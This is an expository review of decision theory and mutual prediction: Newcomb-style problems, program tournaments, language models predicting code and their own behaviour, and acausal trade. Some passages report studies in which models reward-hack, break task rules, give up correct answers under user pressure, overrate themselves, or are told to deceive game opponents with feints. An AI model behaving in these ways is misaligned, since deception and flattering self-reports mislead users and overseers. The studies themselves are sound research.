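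In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor has less time than the agent but more than the agent takes to choose its policy. The predictor can therefore work out the policy and respond to it. The agent will later see exactly what the predictor did, but it chooses its policy before it knows this, when taking one box still looks better. abramdemski considers two ways of filling the box:

- The predictor might put in $1,000,000 if it thinks the agent will take one box with a probability of at least 95 percent. The agent's best policy is then to take one box just over 95 percent of the time. This earns almost $1,000,050 on average, because it also collects the other $1,000 nearly one time in twenty.
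- The predictor might put in an amount proportional to the probability. Each percentage point is then worth $10,000 in the opaque box, compared with $10 from the transparent one, so the best policy is always to take one box.

If the agent chooses its policy too early, it may choose a foolish one because its beliefs are still poor, and if it waits too long, it already knows the prediction. abramdemski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no principle for choosing the right moment. The results also describe what happens as *n* becomes very large, so they guarantee nothing about a particular decision.

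Stuart Armstrong suggested in a comment that the agent could look for problems like this at the beginning and decide then what to do. But an inductor that has hardly run can't recognise them. Richard Ngo suggested adding an intermediate stage, in which the agent's early beliefs determine how it uses somewhat later ones. Martín Soto replied that extra stages don't remove the trade-off. An agent can't generally know which information it would be better off ignoring unless it has already thought about that information or was lucky in its initial beliefs.

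Early choice also fails in the Troll Bridge problem. An agent scores 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 5 for staying put and 0 if the bridge collapses. A troll destroys the bridge whenever the agent is choosing at random to learn. If the agent could prove that crossing scores 0, it would cross only when choosing at random, so the troll would destroy the bridge and crossing would score 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing scores 0, and it stops crossing except at random. Choosing a policy earlier only delays this, because the time for choosing still grows with *n* and eventually becomes long enough to find the proof. abramdemski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted that it works.

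### Whether the problem is fair

No decision theory can do well in every problem. For example, a problem could penalize every agent except those that choose the alphabetically first option because it comes first. Some writers therefore judge decision theories only on fair problems, in which the outcome depends on the agent's choice or on predictions of that choice, not on how the agent reaches it. Newcomb's problem is fair. Agent Simulates Predictor may not be, because a weak predictor might understand one program that takes one box but not a more complicated program that does the same.

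Slepnev defined three classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory, and Agent Simulates Predictor fits none of them. Wei Dai thinks decision theorists should try to solve it anyway, because it captures part of what happens when people bargain. He argues that doing well in this problem needn't mean doing badly in others, since an agent could first identify the kind of problem it faces and then use a suitable decision theory. A weak predictor would still need to be able to follow that first step.

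The problem looks fairer if it occurs many times. If the agent sticks to one policy, a predictor that learns from earlier rounds will eventually know that policy, however complicated the agent's code is. The payoffs then depend only on the policy. But this doesn't help an agent that meets the predictor only once, unless the predictor has seen similar agents before.

### When to simulate and when to be predictable

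An agent with more computing power can always run a weaker agent's program, so it never has to do worse. In these examples, it loses because its decision procedure acts on everything it can work out, and the other side knows this or can prove it.

If the other agent's choice doesn't depend on a prediction of what the agent will do, simulating the other agent can only help, apart from the computing resources it uses. The same is true in zero-sum games, where an agent should also make itself as hard to predict as it can.

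An agent should choose its policy before simulating a predictor if it would gain from being predicted to make one move but would be tempted to make another once it knew the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, being predicted to take only one box is worth $1,000,000, and the temptation is the extra $1,000 from taking both. The agent can still run the simulation later, provided the result doesn't affect its choice and the predictor can tell that it won't. A weak predictor may be unable to check this if the agent computes for a trillion steps before answering, so answering without the simulation is safer.

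Sometimes the agent also has to answer quickly. Suppose the predictor runs the agent for *N* steps and, if it has not answered by then, assumes it will take both boxes. A program that immediately takes one box gets the $1,000,000, but one that first searches for a proof of the best action may be too slow. If *N* is a random number of about 1,000 binary digits, any proof that mentions it must be about that long or longer, so trying every proof in order of length takes more than *N* steps. The search can succeed if *N* is enormous but has a short description, such as 10^(10^(10^10)), and the agent includes its own running time in what it tries to prove.

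Being easy to predict is also valuable against DupocBot, which needs a proof that its opponent cooperates. In the number-writing game, being predictable helps only if the other player will adapt. A player who demands 9 from a program that has already committed to writing 5 gets nothing. Two programs that both commit to 9 before simulating each other also get nothing, whereas an even split would have given them $5 each.

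## How well bounded agents predict one another

Simulating another agent, or making oneself easy for it to predict, is useful only if the predictions are good enough. In the number-writing game, demanding 9 makes sense against a program that is right more than 56 percent of the time. Theorems about what no program can do don't establish how often a bounded agent, which has limited time and memory for its decision, will be right about the opponents it actually meets. Economists have studied whether players can learn to predict each other by watching each other play. More recently, programmers and AI researchers have tested how well particular programs and language models predict one another.

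### Learning from past moves

Suppose two players meet repeatedly and neither can read the other's program. Kalai and Lehrer's condition for the players to learn to predict each other is that each player's initial beliefs give some probability to the strategy the other uses. This condition is called a grain of truth.

A player can learn to predict an opponent even if it starts by giving the opponent's true strategy a small probability. Suppose that strategy is deterministic and its starting probability is 1/100. Whenever the player gives the opponent's actual move a probability of one half or less, the probability of the true strategy at least doubles, because the true strategy makes that move with certainty. A probability can't exceed 1, so 1/100 can double only six times. If the player always guesses the move it considers most likely, it is therefore wrong at most six times, however long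 the game lasts. With a starting probability of one in a million, the limit is 19. If the starting probability is zero, no evidence can raise it, and there is no limit on the number of wrong guesses.

It is much harder to give both players a grain of truth at once, because each player's strategy is a response to its beliefs about the other. In 1997, the economist John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, a player can't both learn to predict a wide range of opponents and have a best response that belongs to a similarly wide range. Repeated Matching Pennies, in which the first player wins if the choices match, shows why:

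1. Suppose the first player uses a deterministic strategy S, which is a best response to that player's beliefs.
2. The second player could use a strategy that calculates what S will play next and plays the opposite. If a program can carry out S, another program can carry out this strategy.
3. Against this opponent, S loses every round.
4. If the first player could learn to predict this opponent, the best response would be to start matching its moves. S never does, so S would not be a best response after all.

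The first player's beliefs must therefore leave it unable to predict the opponent in step 2, a contrarian program playing a long game. If a player's beliefs let it learn to predict every computable opponent, no deterministic program could play that player's best response.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a related result that holds whatever method the players use to learn. They changed the payoffs in Matching Pennies by small random amounts, fixed before the first round, and told each player only its own payoffs. Each player forecasts the other's next move and chooses the best response. Because of these changes, a player is almost never indifferent between heads and tails, so its next move is nearly always definite. If both forecasts were accurate, each player would know the other's move, and the player about to lose would switch. Foster and Young showed that a forecast must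 be far from the true probability in a substantial share of rounds. They attribute this to feedback, since a player has to act on its forecast, and the opponent sees the action and may then behave differently than forecast.

In Matching Pennies, one player always gains by being unpredictable. Players with more to gain from cooperation can be much easier to predict. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, and each can learn this about the other after a few moves.

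### Finding a grain of truth

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a set of strategies that includes a player's best response to opponents who use strategies from the same set. The set contains every strategy that a machine can carry out with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines with access to the same device. A player whose beliefs cover this set can use the oracle to work out its best response, so that response is also in the set.

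This avoids Nachbar's contradiction the same way a reflective oracle handles the contrarian program, by giving random answers where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction.

Under Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, players with these beliefs approach a state in which neither could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that random play can arise here, since a player that maximizes its expected payoff never needs to choose at random.

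That result assumes that the players know the game. If they don't, a player may wrongly believe that some move is disastrous, never try it, and so never find out. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Players who do this also approach a near-equilibrium. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers players who always choose the best move given their beliefs, and players using Thompson sampling sometimes choose another. Wyeth and colleagues extend this work and get a similar result with limit-computable strategies in place of the oracle.

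Agents that learn to predict each other don't necessarily cooperate. Leike points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that two players using Thompson sampling in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may end up defecting in every round, because that is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

Leike describes the solution as purely theoretical, though he hopes that computable approximations will lead to practical methods.

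### A tournament between programs

In 2013, a LessWrong user called AlexMennen ran a tournament in which programs read each other's source code and then played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other program once and had 10 seconds to choose a move. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had defected.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected 80 percent of the time, and the other two defected half the time.

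At least five entries ran their opponent's code to predict its move, and four entries used timers to stop simulations that took too long. If a program chooses its moves at random, simulating it once shows only what it did that time. Sy's entry defects 80 percent of the time, so always guessing "defects" would be right more often than simulating it once, which matches the real move 68 percent of the time. One contestant suggested simulating each opponent ten times to detect randomness, and others said they would have tested for it if they had expected so many random entries.

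Luck also had a large effect on the scores. Three people submitted the same program, which always cooperates, and their entries scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader later ran the whole tournament 100 more times, the three entries' average scores differed by less than 0.1. The table shows how six other entries fared.

| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
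| Quinn | Cooperated only with unconditional cooperators, and otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Simulated the opponent, but defected in every original match | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80 percent of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated the opponent, with a test meant to exploit other simulators | 34 | 34.37 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random, half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
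| rpglover64 | Defected at random, half the time | 38 | 32.03 |

Quinn's entry came first in the reruns, partly because many programs used a poor test. They simulated the opponent playing a program that always cooperates, and cooperated if the opponent did. Quinn's entry passed this test and then defected against them. Their simulations correctly predicted how it would treat an unconditional cooperator, but the programs running the test cooperated only conditionally, and it treated them differently.

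The nine-second wait was a problem for programs that simulated an opponent more than once. HonoreDB's entry did this without a timer and ran out of time against Quinn's. Another entry, by nshepperd, crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself used the command for running code. The entry in last place judged its opponents by whether words such as "quine" appeared in their code. Another contestant submitted a program despite noticing that it cooperated with a program that always defected and defected against itself.

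selbram had built an elaborate simulator because he expected many opponents that would simulate him and copy his move. Several contestants had discussed such programs, which they called mimicbots. Some versions cooperated without simulating a small fraction of the time, just as the grounded program does. Few people submitted one. A commenter argued that the most serious contestants had planned for one another and had neglected the simple programs that made up most of the field. Their programs could read an opponent's code, but the authors had to guess what kinds of opponents there would be.

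Simulation worked better in a 2014 tournament, where each match between two programs lasted 100 rounds. The same three of the eleven programs shared first place in 963 of 1,000 runs. All three used simulation to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. The longest entry, with almost 500 lines of code for classifying its opponents, was eliminated in the first stage of every run.

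Simulation is easier when programs play each other over many rounds, because a program can simulate its opponent in a later round instead of the current one. If both programs simulate only later rounds, the chain of simulations stops at the last round. A program can also observe its opponent's past behavior, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on the opponent's code.

### Language models that read strategies

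Language models can try to predict what a program will do by reasoning about its code without running it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured this ability in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* with a test called SPARC, which uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library of programs. A model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers by running the programs.

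A model might recognise a well-known strategy from its name or from a comment in the code. To prevent this, the study used a masked version of each program, with no comments and with meaningless names for its main parts, and an obfuscated version, in which every name is a random string. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The others either answered immediately or followed an instruction to reason step by step.

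| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, immediately | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The small drop from masked to obfuscated code suggests that the best models were following the logic of the programs and not just recognising familiar names. Step-by-step reasoning helped every model tested both with and without it. Mistral Small's immediate answers were worse than guessing, since always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time. Even o4-mini got about 29 of the 239 masked programs wrong. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the scores are not a good guide to what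 current models can do.

The models were significantly less accurate on strategies that use randomness. Part of the error is unavoidable. If a strategy cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round, it cooperates in all ten rounds about 35 percent of the time, so even the best prediction of whether it will do so is wrong that often.

SPARC is an easy case of prediction in other ways. Many of the strategies are short programs, and tit for tat needs only a few lines. Their opponent makes the same move every time, whatever they do, so simulating ten rounds would always give the right answer for a deterministic strategy. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers acquired in training, and nobody can work out its choices by reading them as one reads a short program. Someone who wants to predict such an agent without running it might instead ask the agent or look at others like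 it.

### Whether a model can predict itself

A language model that knows its own tendencies could predict a copy of itself by working out what it would do. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether models have this self-knowledge. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether its answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on similar data to predict the first one's behaviour. If the first model's knowledge of itself came only from the training data, it should have had no consistent advantage over the second.

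Every model that Binder and colleagues tested predicted itself better than other models predicted it, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.01). One model might simply have been better at making predictions, so they trained pairs in both directions. For example, Llama 70B learned to predict GPT-4o, and GPT-4o learned to predict Llama 70B. Each model still predicted itself better than the other predicted it, but the advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

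One objection is that a model may predict itself well only because it predicts anything similar to itself well. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested this in 2025 by asking 21 open models about grammar and word choice. They compared each model's answers with the probabilities that it and very similar models gave to the same sentences, and found no sign that a model had special access to its own probabilities. If similarity explains self-prediction, a model should predict a close relative about as well as it predicts itself, which would help agents predict others of the same kind.

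In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a broader study, using nine sets of behavioural tests and models from six companies. They ran three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without extra reasoning. They measured how often each model behaved in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user disagreed. They then asked each model to predict its own rates, and compared its predictions with others that didn't depend on self-knowledge.

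The table shows the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 means the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in step with the measured ones, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
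| The model's answer about itself, with its results from other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's answer about it, with the same results | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

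The best predictions of a model's behaviour came from using only the average of what other models did. This is close to Lewis's suggestion that the most readily available replica of a prisoner is another prisoner in the same predicament. But how well averaging worked depended on the behaviour. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, but −0.09 for one test of whether agents break the rules they are supposed to follow during a long task. Models differed so much on that test that the average of the others did not help predict what a model would do.

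The models also described themselves too favourably. Llama-3.3-70B estimated that it would abandon a correct answer under pressure 0 percent of the time in every academic subject. The models' estimates of harmful behaviour in general were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a typical AI agent. The most advanced models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not detectably better at identifying how their own behaviour differed.

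Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and asked about simpler behaviour than Blandfort and Pawar did, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records but not much better at predicting other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so the records became partly out of date. An agent that learns to predict itself can therefore change the behaviour it is predicting, even when no opponent reacts to its forecast.

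Some models have limited access to their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey stresses that failure is still the norm. Noticing an inserted concept is also a much smaller task than predicting which choice a long chain of reasoning will produce. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review the evidence and find no sign that current models can fully simulate their own operations.

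### Opponents that can react

The strategies in SPARC can't change in response to a prediction, and the models in *Strangers to Themselves* gained nothing by defying one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let both sides adapt. Two agents, both running the language model Kimi K2, played a game in ten stages. At each stage, each agent saw the opponent's program from the previous stage, then wrote a new program to play ten rounds for it. The new programs could also read each other's code. An agent could therefore study its opponent carefully and still predict it wrongly, because the opponent was rewriting its program at the same time.

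The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. A player cooperates by taking only its own coins. Language models' training data probably includes a great deal about tit for tat, but in the Coin Game they have to devise their own strategy.

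Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the rest, and only their programs used feints, but in ten runs of each pairing they did not score substantially more than their opponents. The agents told to avoid deception relied heavily on countermeasures. These can limit an agent's losses without an exact prediction of what the opponent will do, so the payoffs are only indirect evidence of how well the agents predicted each other.

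Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a larger experiment, CoopEval, in which six language models made more than 50,000 decisions across five games. Scores run from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone fully cooperates. In single games with no mechanism to encourage cooperation, the average score was 0.072, because recent models nearly always defected. This made their moves easy to predict, but predicting them gave the models no reason to cooperate.

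The average rose to 0.587 when the same models met repeatedly. It rose much less when they met new partners and had to judge them by their records. Models that saw how a partner had recently behaved scored 0.321, while those that also saw how the partner's former partners had behaved, and so on further back, scored only 0.227. In these games with new partners, the models expressed doubt about the other players' intentions in their written reasoning far more often than elsewhere. The models scored 0.801 when they could sign contracts that attached payments to particular moves, which made it much less necessary to guess what the other would do.

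Tewolde suggests that the longer records may have cluttered the models' reasoning. Another possibility is that the models had no shared rule for interpreting the records. A partner might have defected because it is unreliable or because it was punishing another agent, and a model that can't tell which has little basis for predicting what the partner will do next.

Tewolde also reports that language models tend to overestimate how similar they are to other models. An agent that predicts its opponent's choice from what it would do itself will then be too confident. If it cooperates on that basis, its opponents may defect more often than it predicts.

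## Whether attainable prediction is good enough for acausal trade

An agent that overestimates how similar its partner is to itself will do favours that nobody returns. How much error a trade can tolerate depends on the payoffs and, in acausal trade, on whether the partner exists.

### How accurate a prediction has to be

Taking one box in Newcomb's problem has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time, and cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma does if the other player matches one's move with probability above 5/7. Both thresholds are calculated from the probability of the other side's move given one's own. Causal decision theorists such as Lewis do not accept these conditional probabilities as a reason to act.

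*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds no consensus on how accurate the predictor in Newcomb's problem is supposed to be. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price assume 95 percent accuracy when they argue for taking one box, but their argument applies equally well at 51 percent.

However, a predictor's high overall accuracy is a reason to take one box only if its predictions vary with the choice. *Studying Topology of Time Lines Graph leads to an alternative approach* (2019) does the calculation with a separate accuracy for each choice. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the predictor is right about someone who takes one box, and *p*₂ the probability that it is right about someone who takes both. With Nozick's prizes, taking one box pays more if *p*₁ + *p*₂ is above 1.001. Suppose that 90 percent of people take one box and the predictor always predicts one box. It is right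 90 percent of the time, but *p*₁ is 1 and *p*₂ is 0, so the sum is only 1 and everyone should take both boxes.

The same is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let α be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and β the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if 3α is greater than 1 + 4β. If β is 0.1, α has to be above about 0.47. If β is 0.5, even an α of 1 is not enough, because defecting against an opponent that still cooperates half the time does just as well.

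A predictor's good average accuracy may also not apply to the agent relying on it. *When to take one box, when to take two* points out that if a predictor is right about 90 percent of people, a chooser might have a trait, shared by fewer than 10 percent, that makes the predictor's record with everyone else irrelevant.

### Partners who may not exist

In both Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent knows who is on the other side. According to the introductory article *Acausal trade*, acausal traders need not be similar to each other, know what the other is like, or even know that the other exists. They may have to estimate the probability that a suitable partner exists.

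Suppose an agent can do a favour that lowers its own utility by *c* and raises the receiver's by *b*. A distant partner, which exists with probability *q*, can do the same in return. If the partner exists, it matches the agent's choice with probability *p*.

- If the agent does the favour, it expects *qpb* − *c*.
- If it doesn't, it expects *q*(1 − *p*)*b*, because the partner may return a favour that it wrongly predicted.

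An agent gains more by doing the favour if *q*(2*p* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*. When *q* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.8, *b* must be more than about 17 times *c*. The table gives the minimum ratio of *b* to *c* for other values.

| Probability that the partner exists | *p* = 0.55 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 17 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 167 | 111 | 100 |

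Improving accuracy helps a great deal when it is close to one half, but much less above 0.8. Going from 0.8 to perfect prediction reduces the required ratio by 40 percent, while going from a probability of 0.1 that a partner exists to certainty reduces it by 90 percent.

The formula also assumes that every partner tries to match the agent's choice. Some partners might always do favours, and others might never do them, whatever they predict. The agent expects the same from these partners whether or not it does the favour, so they don't affect the comparison. If only a share *s* of possible partners reciprocate, and those partners predict the agent correctly with probability *r*, the condition becomes *qs*(2*r* − 1)*b* > *c*. With *q* at 0.1, *s* at 0.05 and *r* at 0.9, *b* must be more than 250 times *c*.

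The best language model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test predicted correctly about 88 percent of the time when it read a simple program's code. If acausal traders could predict each other that well, *q* and *s* would usually be the bigger obstacles. But distant traders don't have each other's code to read.

### Armstrong's barriers

Stuart Armstrong examined these obstacles in a 2017 series of posts also called *Acausal trade*. His basic model is a set of closed rooms, each of which may contain an agent. An agent can act only in its own room, where it can give up some of what it wants in order to produce something that an agent in another room would want. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others value.

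Uncertainty about partners reduces trade in two ways: partners are rarer, and each one offers less. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". Suppose each of two agents can benefit the other by an amount *x* but loses *x*²/2 by doing so, so that each further unit requires a larger loss than the last. If both certainly exist and reason alike, each provides 1 unit and loses 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If each thinks the other exists with probability *q*, the best amount to provide is only *q*. Each then loses *q*²/2 and receives *q* units with probability *q*, for an average net gain of *q*²/2. When *q* is 0.1, the average gain is 0.005, a hundredth of the gain under certainty, although the partner is only ten times less likely to exist.

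Inaccurate prediction has the same effect. If *p* is the probability that an existing partner matches the agent's choice, the best amount to provide is *q*(2*p* − 1). With *q* at 0.1 and *p* at 0.8, this is 0.06 units, and the gain over providing nothing is 0.0018, less than half a percent of the original 0.5. Any accuracy above one half supports some trade in this model, because the first small favours require almost no sacrifice, but poor prediction makes the trade tiny. A fixed overhead, such as the effort of working out what the partner wants, could easily exceed a gain that small.

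In larger networks, the loss isn't always more than proportional. If every favour benefits only one partner, an agent that loses a partner that was certain to exist loses only the gain from that partner. The double decrease returns if one favour can benefit several partners with fewer resources than separate favours would take.

It also depends on the bargaining rule. Armstrong considers agents who keep to the deal they would have made before any of them knew whether they would exist. If both are equally likely to exist, each provides the full unit however small *q* is, and there is no double decrease. But at a *q* of 0.1, an agent that does exist gives up 0.5 and gets back 0.1 on average. Armstrong leaves such deals out of his basic model, in which an agent has no obligation to the values it might have had. At the other extreme, agents who join only if they expect to gain personally make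 the double decrease worse.

Distant agents may know how often life evolves and what kinds of agents it tends to produce, but they can't know that a particular unusual agent exists. Armstrong notes that an agent can treat its own existence as evidence that its type is fairly common, but only agents of the same type have that evidence. An unusual agent may therefore be able to trade much only with agents of its own type.

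An unusual agent also has less reason to keep its side of a trade. In Armstrong's example, a community of humans who all want the same thing appoints one person to decide for everyone, and by coincidence this person's decision theory is unrelated to anyone else's. Distant agents could not know this, so the person's choice doesn't affect how they treat humanity, and defecting can be rational. The community can't plan to exploit this, because the appointment would then not be a coincidence and distant agents could foresee it. Armstrong concludes that if every agent is unusual enough, there may be no acausal trade.

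Some values are also easier to trade in than others. Armstrong's ideal case is one agent that likes staples and another that likes green objects, since both can make green staples with almost no extra effort. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible is easy to help from a distance, but someone who wants high average happiness is much harder to help, because extra happy people may not raise the average. An agent that wants every node in its own network to know every other node's name gains nothing from a second network elsewhere.

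Agents may also disagree about what counts as a fair exchange. Those that accept many notions of fairness can join larger trading networks but will probably gain less from each partner. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats cooperation between distant agents as a bargaining problem in which they must choose a compromise without knowing each other's values or circumstances. Better prediction doesn't necessarily settle such disputes. In the number-writing game, two programs that have both committed to demanding 9 get nothing, even if each predicts the other perfectly.

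### A choice that depends on one's own

The forum post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* answers the objection about uncertainty by comparing acausal trades to ordinary bets. People trade without being sure that the other side will deliver, and they offer less when they are less sure. The post imagines a history student who learns of a civilisation that would donate to charity in return for apples left in certain places. The student has no evidence that the civilisation died out, so leaving an apple might be a good bet that its descendants will donate.

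A commenter replies that this example still has a causal link, because a descendant could find the apple and donate as a result. If the two were in separate universes, nobody would ever find it. At most, the agent could believe that a distant civilisation expects an apple and donates for that reason. If so, the donation happens whether or not the agent leaves an apple, so the agent can keep it.

The argument for leaving the apple works only if the distant civilisation's expectation depends on the agent's actual decision. In the formula, this means *s* must be above zero and *r* above one half. Copies satisfy this automatically. For other agents, someone has to show why the expectation would have been different if the agent had decided differently, and a general belief that apple-leavers exist doesn't show that.

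Other commenters argue that the agent can't tell which favour to do. For every partner that wants an apple in a certain place, there may be another that wants the place kept clear. One commenter compares this to a standard objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The objection is that many incompatible gods might reward belief, and nothing singles out one of them. If half the reciprocating partners reward the apple and the other half equally reward its absence, the expected gain is zero however accurate the predictions are.

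This objection is strongest against arbitrary requests, and weaker when there is reason to think one preference is more common than its opposite. For instance, evolved creatures that want to survive may be more common than ones that want to die out.

### Shared contracts

Vladimir_Nesov argues that acausal traders don't need to model each other in detail. Two large, complicated agents can each let the same small computation determine some narrow part of their behaviour. He calls this computation a contract and compares it to laws, social norms and moral principles, each of which controls the same small part of many people's behaviour. The contract's result doesn't depend on who runs it or why, just as 23 + 17 is 40 whoever does the addition.

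The procedure has three steps:

1. Each agent agrees to give the contract some influence over what it does, before finding out what the contract will conclude.
2. The contract considers the whole range of situations in which agents might be following it, and chooses a policy for all of them. It doesn't favour the situation in which any particular copy of it is running.
3. Each agent carries out the part of the policy that applies to its own situation.

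A critic in the same discussion asked how this would work with a hypothetical predictor in a region that split off from ours before we were born. The predictor will donate $1,000,000 to charity if someone here burns $1,000, and only $1,000 otherwise. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the known fact about the predictor acts as the contract. Both sides know it, and that is enough for one to decide to burn the money and the other to decide to make the $1,000,000 donation.

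The critic then asked how anyone could know that a huge, messy agent would follow a contract instead of laughing at those who waste resources on it. Vladimir_Nesov answered that the signatories don't need to know this about any particular agent. The contract reasons about the whole class of agents that might follow it, and may need only a rough estimate of their number. A comment under *Who's afraid of acausal trades* adds that a contract's policy can depend on who signs it, which gives each signatory some influence over the others.

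This account removes most of the computation. It is also less fragile than CliqueBot, because the agents need to share only the contract and can differ in every other way. But *s*, the share of agents whose behaviour depends on one's own, is now the share who follow the same contract, and the agents still have to estimate it. They must also arrive at the same contract without communicating. Vladimir_Nesov suggests that they could find it by giving more weight to simpler programs, and that each agent should follow a mixture of many contracts. He gives no worked example of two strangers choosing the same ones. The problem does not arise in the example with the burned money, which assumes that both sides already know the relevant fact.

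### Norms instead of trades between pairs

Critch reaches a similar position from his work on proofs. In *Acausal normalcy*, he rejects the usual story in which two civilisations simulate each other and make a bargain. He points out that written arguments would need far less computation. He also thinks a civilisation should produce things that a great many others would value, since all of them might reciprocate, rather than look for one partner with peculiar tastes.

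Critch considers norms even more important than trades. He imagines civilisations asking whether they should support a norm if reflecting on that support turns out well. This reasoning has a structure similar to Payor's lemma, though it sounds circular. He sees moral philosophy as a rough attempt at such reflection. His main candidate for a norm is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. The norm would require cosmic visitors to get a civilisation's consent before entering its territory.

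A widely shared norm reduces the problem of unknown partners, because it doesn't matter which of its followers exist. However, there is little evidence that distant civilisations share a given norm. The lemma shows that programs of a certain form will cooperate, but not that distant civilisations resemble such programs. Human moral traditions are evidence from only one species, and Critch accepts that even among humans, these norms are not compelling enough for everyone to follow.

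One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* accepts that such norms can be worked out but doubts that they matter yet, comparing humanity to foolish explorers entering a jungle, whose existing customs won't protect them. Another argues that Critch's method can't fully replace simulation, because without simulation an agent can cooperate only with those it can already prove will cooperate if it does. Simulating other agents makes its behaviour depend on theirs, and so creates partners that would not otherwise exist.

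Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a numerical example of the gains from producing what many others value. Suppose a million people each value copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as some good that everyone values. If they all produce the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, so each is 1,000 times better off. On Earth, each person would prefer to let the others contribute. Among agents with correlated decisions, not contributing is evidence that the others won't either, which removes the incentive to free-ride.

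Like Oesterheld, Forethought argues that even a 1 percent correlation could matter with enough partners. If switching makes each partner 1 percentage point more likely to switch, about 100,000 partners are enough to justify giving up something valued 1,000 times as much. The calculation doesn't require predicting any particular agent, but it does require estimating the ratio of correlated agents who share the wider value to those who share the private one. The people who wrote the analysis disagree about that ratio. The calculation also assumes that agents want to cooperate acausally, which depends on their decision theories.

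### Simulating a sample of civilisations

A 2026 forum discussion began with the claim that if our world is a simulation, someone is using it for acausal trade. Even a simulation made for entertainment or social science would contain information about who gains power and what they value, and would-be traders could buy that information from whoever ran the simulation. A sceptic replied that people produce useful information far more often than they sell it.

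The more serious objection was that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all. A civilisation could simulate only a sample, then decide how to trade based on what is typical. Each would then be tempted to accept favours from civilisations that hadn't simulated it in particular, and do none in return. If enough civilisations did this, trade could break down.

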